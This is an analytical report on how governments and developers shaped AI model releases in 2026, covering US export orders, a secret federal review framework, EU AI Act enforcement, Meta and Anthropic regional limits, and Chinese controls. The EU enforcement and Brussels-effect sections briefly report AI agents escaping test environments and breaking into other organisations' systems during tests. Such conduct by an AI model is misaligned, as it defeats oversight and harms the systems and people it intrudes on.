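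On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) writes that the limited stage lasted two weeks, which puts the general release at about 9 July.

No known order compelled OpenAI to wait, and Altman's post suggests that it did not want to. Earlier multinationals often resisted such requests, as BP did when Edward Heath demanded more oil. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department took its main rival's best models off the market. Fear of a similar letter is the most likely explanation, though OpenAI may also have wanted the administration's goodwill for other reasons. De Mooy thinks the developers probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying, as the expected-loss rule predicts.

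### Who receives new models first

Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable. A bank that gets the model a month before its public release can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool, and a security company can improve its products before its competitors do. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

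De Mooy wrote in early August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She considers this an industrial policy without accountability, because researchers and smaller firms have no standing to negotiate a place. The Center for American Progress raises a more political danger, that an administration could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. The case is hypothetical, but the executive order would not clearly prevent it.

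The government has good reasons to choose some recipients itself. Hospitals, power companies and water utilities may need protection more urgently than a developer's best customers, and the government may know which suppliers have connections to foreign intelligence. It could publish the eligibility rules without revealing what it knows about suppliers, and keep individual names secret where disclosure would help an attacker.

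Some foreign organisations do get access to American models. OpenAI has given its cyber models to the EU's cybersecurity agency and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. But an allied government that receives a model through an American company can't be sure of keeping it. Axios reports that the June shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

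### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. An official said they had finished it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Secret review rules favour the companies that have seen them. Those companies can plan their training, tests and launch dates around the rules, while a new competitor has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules.

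The best available description of the framework's contents is second-hand. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), from a conservative outlet, relays an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. The sources said the framework covers closed models that could threaten national security and exempts open ones. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a secure environment and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it. If the last point is right, taking part delays a developer's launch and also keeps its researchers from fully using their newest model for a month.

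An exemption for open-weight models would benefit the companies that publish them, but it would leave a security gap because nobody can recall the models after release. The government may have doubted that it could control such models at all.

By 13 October the White House had not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unanswered questions about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters because in September the White House asked developers to let American agencies test new models before British agencies did. Outsiders can't tell whether that request applied a rule in the framework or was a separate decision.

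Since August, the public has seen the government's influence mainly through companies' descriptions of their launches. For example, Anthropic's remarks about admitting more partners to Mythos 5.1 show that the company is still coordinating with the government, but not that officials reviewed the model under the framework or decided to limit it to American organisations.

A separate agreement covers developers' internal controls. On 3 December, companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates let outsiders check whether the companies follow through, which nobody can do for the release framework while its terms are secret.

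### Is remote use of a model an export?

The June order rested on a legal theory that no court is known to have tested. If a customer in Paris types a question and a computer in Virginia sends back an answer, the model does not leave the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the company has exported anything in that case.

American rules define two relevant kinds of export: sending or taking a controlled item out of the country, and a deemed export to a foreign person inside the United States. An Anthropic engineer who can read the model's weights probably has access to the technology itself. A customer sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. The government therefore had a much stronger case about some of Anthropic's foreign staff than about its millions of users.

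Existing rules mostly favour Anthropic on this point. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The Commerce Department could answer that access to a model can give away what it has learned. A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving that program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Given that, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to an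 AI model a deemed export.

Alan Zachary Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a particular answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as a weapon component. This would justify restricting those answers, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

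The letter had other weak points. The regulation it cited covers military intelligence users from particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The department also cited a law on emerging technologies, and the House members asked whether it had followed that law's requirements for consultation and public notice. Kessler later said that no other agency had conducted a review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

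The Biden-era rule on model weights might have given the government a firmer legal basis, but the Trump administration had rescinded it. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has forbidden using it to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models are protected information of this kind. Because the department withdrew the controls a week later, a court might decide there is nothing left to rule on. The department could then use the same legal theory in its next letter. Anthropic had a stronger reason to sue than any customer, but it got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, and a lawsuit might have taken longer.

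Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that covers remote access. It is already considering a bill that would ban Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips or using them remotely (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A similar provision for models would give the government clearer authority and give companies a specific law they could challenge.

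### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress argues that the executive order, the action against Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system. The administration's formal answer is the clause in the order that says it does not create one. Comparing what happened with the usual features of a licence helps separate the parts of the Center's claim.

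| Feature of a licensing system | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| A developer needs permission before release | No published rule requires it; OpenAI waited for clearance, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 before the framework existed |
| The government can stop a release | The June letter did so in practice |
| A developer that declines review faces a penalty | No known case, but Kessler linked review to the government's export powers |
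| Criteria, deadlines and appeals are known | The 30-day limit is public; the rest of the framework is not |

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the Center's view. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. The process is hard to call voluntary because he mentioned those controls as the alternative.

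The evidence from actual releases is thinner, consisting mainly of two episodes within a month, both before the agencies had finished the framework. If a developer openly declined review and launched anyway, and the government did nothing, that would count against the Center's claim. If the government instead sent such a developer an "is informed" letter, the claim would be very hard to deny. Until one of these happens, "licensing in all but name" is a better description of the summer of 2026 than of a settled system.

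In some ways the arrangement protects companies less than a licence would. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, learn why they were refused, and appeal. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the technical thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption strength, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. She proposes a time limit on AI reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.

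Even so, the security case for acting quickly is strong. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Attackers can use a serious bypass within hours of learning about it, while ordinary rulemaking takes months. Publishing the evidence could also teach others how to repeat the bypass. De Mooy and the Center accept that the government may need to review or restrict dangerous models, and the Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

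This argument justifies a fast decision better than it justifies lasting secrecy. If officials must act on a Friday evening, they can still give the company their evidence the next week and publish a summary once it has fixed the flaw. The argument also depends on the danger being real. Kessler said his department had assessed the risk, but when members of Congress asked about the analysis, he referred them to CAISI, whose findings on the two models are not public. Anthropic's tests suggest the danger was not real, but the company had an interest in that result because it wanted its product back.

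Some critics suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Anthropic received an order with 90 minutes' notice, while OpenAI received a request before launch, which gives this suspicion some support. But Anthropic's models were already public when the government learned of the flaw, and OpenAI had told officials its plans in advance. The administration also lifted the controls within three weeks. In October, Anthropic announced an expanded agreement to supply Claude to government agencies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). The available evidence neither establishes retaliation nor rules it out.

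Congress may replace these improvised arrangements. Democrats won both houses in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies. The Center wants a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, which would protect it from being singled out but would also impose the same burdens on its rivals. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

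### Questions to ask of a release

When a developer delays, limits or withdraws a model and its home government may be involved, four questions help to establish what happened.

A named official's letter is better evidence of government intervention than a company's remark that it is "working with" the government. It also helps to know who alerted the officials, since a competitor, investor or supplier may have interests of its own. The date of the first contact matters because a later order looks less abrupt if officials raised a concern before launch and the company went ahead.

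**Under what power did the government act?** The answer should name a law or regulation, or state that the government only made a request. If it was a request, the next question is what the government could have done if the company had refused, and whether it had recently done that to someone else. A company may also use a request as an excuse for a delay it wanted anyway, for example because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Plans and statements from before the request can help rule this out.

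**What changed in the model?** If independent testers find a new safeguard effective, that suggests safety was at least part of the purpose. If only the launch date or the customer list changed, the government may have wanted time to protect its own networks, or it may have wanted control. A change to the model can also have drawbacks, such as making it refuse legitimate work, and the company's announcement may mention these only briefly.

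**Who gained access first?** The list of early recipients should match the stated reason for the restriction. If the reason is defending critical infrastructure, the list should include utilities, hospitals and the companies that maintain widely used software. A list made up mostly of the government's political allies or the developer's largest customers would need another explanation. It also matters how long the early recipients had the model before everyone else, and whether organisations in allied countries with the same need had to wait longer.

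## Judging where a developer chooses to release

Developers also exclude countries even when their home governments have not told them to. In 2024 Meta began withholding some of its models from the EU, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. A company may have several reasons for such a choice and announce only one.

### Four reasons for leaving a country out

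Legal cost is what the company expects to spend on following local law, plus the fines it risks. Security is concern about what certain users might do with the model. Commercial timing covers ordinary business reasons for launching later in some places, such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished translation. Bargaining means offering or withholding a product to influence a regulator.

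| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cost | The product arrives after the company changes the part that the law restricts | The same product arrives unchanged under the same law |
| Security | The restriction follows dangerous users or abilities, in every country | People in the excluded country can use the model through another company's product |
| Commercial timing | Countries without a comparable law wait just as long | Only countries under one law wait, although the company has the capacity to serve them |
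| Bargaining | The company links the launch to a pending decision by the regulator | The restriction stays in place after the regulator has given way |

These signs are seldom conclusive. For instance, regulators can explain how they read a law without anyone changing its text, and that may make an unchanged product much less risky to launch.

Legal risk usually gives a company a reason to delay a release, but not to withhold it permanently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product would earn $50 million a month in the EU, and the company sees a 10 per cent chance of a $1.5 billion fine if it launches before a regulator has clarified the rules. The expected fine is $150 million, or three months of earnings, so waiting makes sense if the regulator will clarify the rules within three months. If the chance of a fine is 2 per cent, the expected fine is $30 million and the company should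 wait no longer than about 18 days. A company that stays out of the EU for years probably fears a much larger loss, expects to earn little there or has another reason.

### What EU law requires of model providers

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and must notify the European Commission while such a model is still in development. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, added in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre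 incidentes com IA* (2026) that providers must have outside experts test very capable models and must monitor those models after launch.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. A developer could therefore postpone some compliance costs by keeping an older model on sale in Europe and holding back its successor.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists what its AI Office can now do:

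- request information
- request access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require the provider to reduce a risk
- have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose a fine

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, and for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million it would be 30 per cent of annual turnover. The law therefore gives small developers more reason than large ones to avoid Europe, at least until they know how strictly the Commission will apply it.

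The Commission has moved cautiously so far. It describes informal compliance talks as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

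One set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in the informal talks. The AI Office called them "simple" requests, but a model provider that ignores one risks a fine, according to Mondaq. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said the office was still analysing the replies to the first round.

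No fine or market restriction under these powers is publicly known. So a developer that keeps a model out of Europe because of the AI Act is reacting mainly to paperwork and to what it fears the Commission may do later. The law's scope is also unsettled. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before release.

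### Signing the code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

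| Developer | Position in summer 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral | Signed the whole code | Still signatories |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Unchanged |
| Meta | Refused to sign | Still absent |

About 26 companies initially signed the European Commission's AI Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's September 2026 list has 21 full signatories plus xAI, and includes no Chinese developers.

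A company's signature on the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice is weak evidence that it likes the rules. Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. xAI's partial signature is more informative, because the company was at least willing to promise the safety work but rejected the other commitments. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Its complaint was therefore about the legal burden of the rules.

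Meta refused to sign the code, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the law, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must show their compliance by other means. Meta's products remained on the European market. The code has no signing deadline, so Meta can still offer to sign later as a concession, and bargaining may be part of the reason it has held out. Its stated objection would also lead it to refuse, so it is impossible to tell from the refusal alone which reason mattered more.

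### Meta's models in Europe

Meta's longest-running exclusion of Europe began in July 2024, before the code existed. The company said it would withhold from the EU its future multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Data regulators had told Meta it might be breaking privacy law by training on Facebook and Instagram posts, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Meta still offered its text-only Llama 3.1 models in the EU.

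In September 2024 Meta excluded the EU from the licence terms for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, and it did the same for Llama 4 in April 2025. The terms gave no rights to people domiciled in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there, except as users of a finished product. A programmer in Berlin could not lawfully build an app on the models but could use one that an American company had built.

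Security is an unlikely reason for Meta's exclusion of European developers, because the exception still let Europeans use the model's abilities. Avoiding legal costs is a more likely reason, since the exclusion protected Meta from claims over its own dealings with those developers. There is also evidence that Meta was bargaining with regulators. In September 2024, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives signed an open letter asking EU regulators for clearer and more consistent decisions on training data, and warned that Europe might otherwise miss out on new models.

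Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, provides a partial test of these explanations because it eventually reached the EU. TechRadar's *Meta AI can imagine anything… except operating in the EU* describes Meta's 2024 plan to offer the chatbot in 43 countries but not in the EU. In March 2025, Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* announced it for 41 European countries, including those in the EU.

The EU's main privacy law had not changed in between, but the product had. McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, reports that the European version offered only text chat, in six languages, and that Meta had not trained it on EU users' data. European data protection authorities had also published a joint opinion in December 2024 on how privacy law applies to AI models. Releasing the same product under the same law would have suggested that the law had never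 really prevented a launch, but given these changes, legal cost remains the best explanation for most of the delay.

EU privacy law may not fully explain the delay, since at least 14 of the 41 countries were outside the EU. Some of them have similar privacy laws, but their wait also suggests that Meta found it convenient to treat much of Europe as one region. The limit on training data ended in May 2025, when Meta began training its models on public posts by adults in the EU after giving them a form to object.

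Meta has since moved away from open weights for its main models. Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, is closed. *Life After Llama* describes it as available through Meta's website and app, with an early version for selected business partners. Because Meta runs the service, it can now restrict a model to certain countries more effectively than it could with a licence that people may ignore. It introduced its image generator, Muse Image, to WhatsApp chats in "select countries" first and planned to add more, according to Euronext's *Meta expands generative AI tools Muse Image rollout*. Gradual launches are common, so this one does not by itself show that Meta left out the EU. It would look more like a response to EU law if all 27 members waited while comparable countries did not, or if Europeans again got a reduced version.

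### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already barred people in China and several other countries from using Claude, but companies based there reached it through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an excluded country, including any that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in one. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and calls it the first such policy at a major American AI company.

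Under Anthropic's rules, a Singapore firm loses access if a Shanghai company owns 60 per cent of it. If the stake were 40 per cent, the firm would pass the numerical test, but it might still fail the broader one if the Shanghai company controlled it in some other way. Indirect ownership is harder to judge. If the Singapore firm in the first example owned 60 per cent of a German subsidiary, the Shanghai company's share of that subsidiary would be 60% × 60% = 36%, even though there is a majority owner at each step. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether to multiply the stakes or look for a majority at each step.

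Employees' nationality makes no difference under this rule. An American who works for a Chinese-owned company in California loses access, while a Chinese citizen at a German company in Munich keeps it. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, depended on nationality.

Anthropic justified its ban on sales to Chinese firms by arguing that Chinese law can compel them to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate, and that they might use Claude for military purposes. It also feared that they would train their own models on Claude's answers and then compete with American and allied companies. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's revenue was then running at more than $5 billion a year, so a $200 million loss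 would have been at most about 4 per cent.

Anthropic lost revenue by excluding customers based on who owns them, which is moderate evidence that it acted for security reasons. But it could afford the loss, and some of the excluded customers might have become rivals. Anthropic mentioned both security and commercial risks from copying a model through its answers, since the copy could help an army or compete at a lower price. The rule also excludes harmless businesses, such as a Chinese-owned restaurant chain, because ownership is easier to check than intentions.

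Anthropic may have adopted the ban partly to improve its bargaining position with Washington. In the same announcement it called for strong export controls, which would have looked odd if it had kept selling to Chinese-owned firms. Avoiding legal costs is a less convincing motive because no American law is known to have required the ownership test, and commercial timing explains little because Anthropic gave no date for lifting the ban. If the company kept the rule after Washington relaxed its own policy towards China, that would be evidence that it acted out of conviction. The rule's practical effect is uncertain, partly because Chinese companies can use capable open-weight models from Chinese developers.

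### OpenAI's and Google's regional limits

Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China. OpenAI restricted access by customers' location, while Anthropic also restricted it by who owned them. Google does not offer its Gemini app in mainland China either. These absences are weak evidence of either company's motives, because the Chinese government blocks many American websites and requires approval for public chatbots, so OpenAI and Google could not enter the market simply by changing their minds.

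In May 2023, Google extended Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to 180 countries but left out the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google released Bard in the EU in July, after improving its explanations to users and giving them more control over their data. The regulator's public complaint and the changes that followed make the burden of complying with privacy law a strong explanation for the delay.

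OpenAI's video generator, Sora, is a less clear case. OpenAI launched it in December 2024, but not in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. It added all three in late February 2025, although the relevant laws had not changed in any major way. Regulation may have caused the delay. But demand was so high at launch that OpenAI had to pause new sign-ups, so a shortage of computing power could also have contributed.

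### Allied access to restricted cyber models

A developer whose model is especially good at finding software flaws has to decide which countries' defenders to help first. In April 2026, about 50 organisations had access to the Mythos preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites an unnamed person who listed countries friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, India, Japan and Australia. CPO Magazine reported that the new members included NATO, Samsung and South Korea's internet security agency.

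The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for longer. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. Cyber Daily reports that the Commission welcomed the offer and said it had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to Mythos. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote that the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The previous week Anthropic had declined a meeting with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

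By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the first reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 came in September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay to disagreements over the scope of access and to the US restrictions in June. ENISA may use the model only for defence, and it did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

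Security is a good reason to vet recipients and limit them to defensive work, but it does not explain why Anthropic's position changed within a few weeks in May. OpenAI's offer had put Anthropic under pressure, and the Commission was about to gain enforcement powers over both companies, so competition and bargaining probably both contributed. Still, Anthropic was preparing a much wider expansion at the time and may have intended to include ENISA anyway. Legal cost can't be the main reason for either offer, because both were voluntary. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes this dependence on voluntary access as uncomfortable for a regulator.

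OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a similar mixture of public and commercial purposes. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and partnerships. Its stated goal is to protect services that Americans rely on and, with partners, to help defenders around the world. The money could help hospitals or water companies that cannot afford the best tools. It could also get them used to OpenAI's products, and providing the access may cost the company less than the headline figure. A published count of recipients by country would show how much of the help reaches foreign organisations.

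The Commission wants to depend less on such offers. It is working with ENISA on a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform will give developers a safer way to share a model, but access to models they don't sell in Europe will still require their consent and the US government's.

### Whether strict host rules raise safety elsewhere

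Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can spread beyond Europe. A company that can't afford to lose the European market may follow EU rules everywhere, because one product is cheaper to make than two. Applied to AI, this would mean strict European rules also make models safer for users in Brazil or India. The opposing claim is that developers launch later in Europe and change nothing elsewhere.

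Whether a regional rule affects users elsewhere depends partly on what it covers. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before copying it to data centres around the world, so better testing to satisfy European regulators should benefit everyone who uses that model. A developer can more easily limit its compliance to one region when the rules cover local users' data, as Meta did when it left EU data out of its chatbot's training.

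The record on privacy law mostly supports the second claim. Bard came to Europe about two months late, and Meta AI came even later, with fewer features. But privacy law was not meant to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons, so these delays are poor evidence about the safety duties in the AI Act.

There is still little evidence about those duties. Most large American developers have accepted the code's safety chapter, but this may not show a Brussels effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, and the code may have mostly recorded what they already did. Both companies had signed the code before their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, so signing did not prevent those failures. However, the incidents that became public in July happened before the Commission could enforce anything.

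A fairer test would follow one safeguard across countries. If the AI Office required a developer to fix a model and the developer made the same fix in countries with no such law, that would be evidence of the Brussels effect. If the developer fixed only the European version, or withdrew the model from Europe and sold it unchanged elsewhere, the critics would be right. Meta is a useful comparison because it has the same legal duties as the code's signatories but has not signed it. If its testing improved as much as theirs after August 2026, the law would deserve more of the credit than the code.

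Even a delay limited to some countries can affect safety. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and a country that received the model a month later would have got the corrected version. But delaying a model that helps defenders reduces safety. American companies were already using Mythos to repair their software while ENISA was still negotiating for access.

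## Judging releases by Chinese developers

Organisations that cannot get an American model, or fear suddenly losing one, can often download a Chinese one. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a newsletter article by the Stanford researcher Graham Webster, estimates that Chinese laboratories supply nearly all the world's up-to-date open language models. Among these laboratories, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba's main business is online shopping, and Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, has raised money from private investors and from funds run by Chinese cities. All of them need customers and staff, and all answer to a government that wants both to spread Chinese AI abroad and to control it.

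### What the Chinese state can do

Published laws, confirmed practice and anonymous reports all contribute to the usual picture of Chinese control, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

| Means | Law | Confirmed practice | Known only from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for public AI services | In force since August 2023 | The regulator publishes lists of registered services | |
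| Chip purchases | Import licences, case by case | Few approved American chips arrived | What officials told individual buyers |
| Travel by key staff | Exit bans for some breaches of technology-export rules, since September 2026 | | Prior approval for leading staff and some relatives |
| Foreign investment and sales | Security review since 2021 | The order against the sale of Manus | Exit bans on two Manus founders |
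| Exports of models | Draft controls; interim registration since October 2026 | Two developers registered, according to an account linked to state television | Talks on limiting foreign access |

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep it from producing forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. These duties come from the Interim Measures of 2023, which do not apply to services that the public in China cannot use. The measures therefore largely do not cover publishing weights for foreign users. But foreign users may still notice their effects, because developers build some political discipline into the weights before release, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

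Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 force developers to use Chinese chips or manage with less computing power. The small number of deliveries is on the record, but accounts of what Chinese officials told particular buyers mostly come from anonymous sources.

Reports of travel limits have the same weakness. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* relayed a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

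A published regulation gives such limits a partial legal basis. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) explains that since 15 September the authorities can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The reported approvals go further because they cover people not accused of any offence, so the regulation does not confirm Bloomberg's account. American deemed-export rules are also meant to keep know-how at home, but they restrict what foreign staff can see rather than where citizens can travel.

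### The Manus acquisition

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its users. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022 and raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. Within months the company moved its core staff to Singapore, laid off dozens of people in China and blocked Chinese users. *Caught between great powers* (2026), an AFP report published by Anews, cites one source who said the main reason was an unexpected American investigation into Benchmark under rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI. If the source is right, American policy helped drive the company out of China before the Chinese government tried to stop it leaving.

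In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Its notice was one sentence long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the notice referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, apparently to reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore company.

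*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the law behind the order. A foreign investor must file for review before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. An investor has control if it holds more than half the shares, or a smaller stake that gives it material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. They can approve the deal, attach conditions or forbid it.

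The commission gave no reasons. Zhou, who practises law in Beijing, infers that officials worried about losing technology and data, wanted to stop companies from escaping Chinese rules by moving offshore, and did not want to strengthen an American rival. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, likewise mentioned critical technology, data security and the company's restructuring. Zhou's explanation is plausible, but neither it nor CGTN's commentary establishes the commission's actual reasons.

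Beijing could enforce the order because the parties still had a lot to lose in China. Butterfly Effect remained registered there, and two of its founders reportedly could not leave the country during the review. Meta also had Chinese advertisers, though it has not said that they influenced its decision. In early June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and that some users' data had to be deleted to satisfy regulators, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

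The case is strong evidence that a company that moves its headquarters is still subject to its home government while that government can act against its founders and legal registration. It is weaker evidence about releases, because Beijing stopped Meta from acquiring a team and its technology but did not stop foreigners from using the product.

### Export controls on models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The list has covered algorithms since 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok. The commerce ministry said the new controls would prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control.

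Accounts differ on which models China's draft AI export controls would cover. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they would cover models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Important data is data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the size threshold. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, treats the data condition and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control, and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. On that reading, the rules would cover more models.

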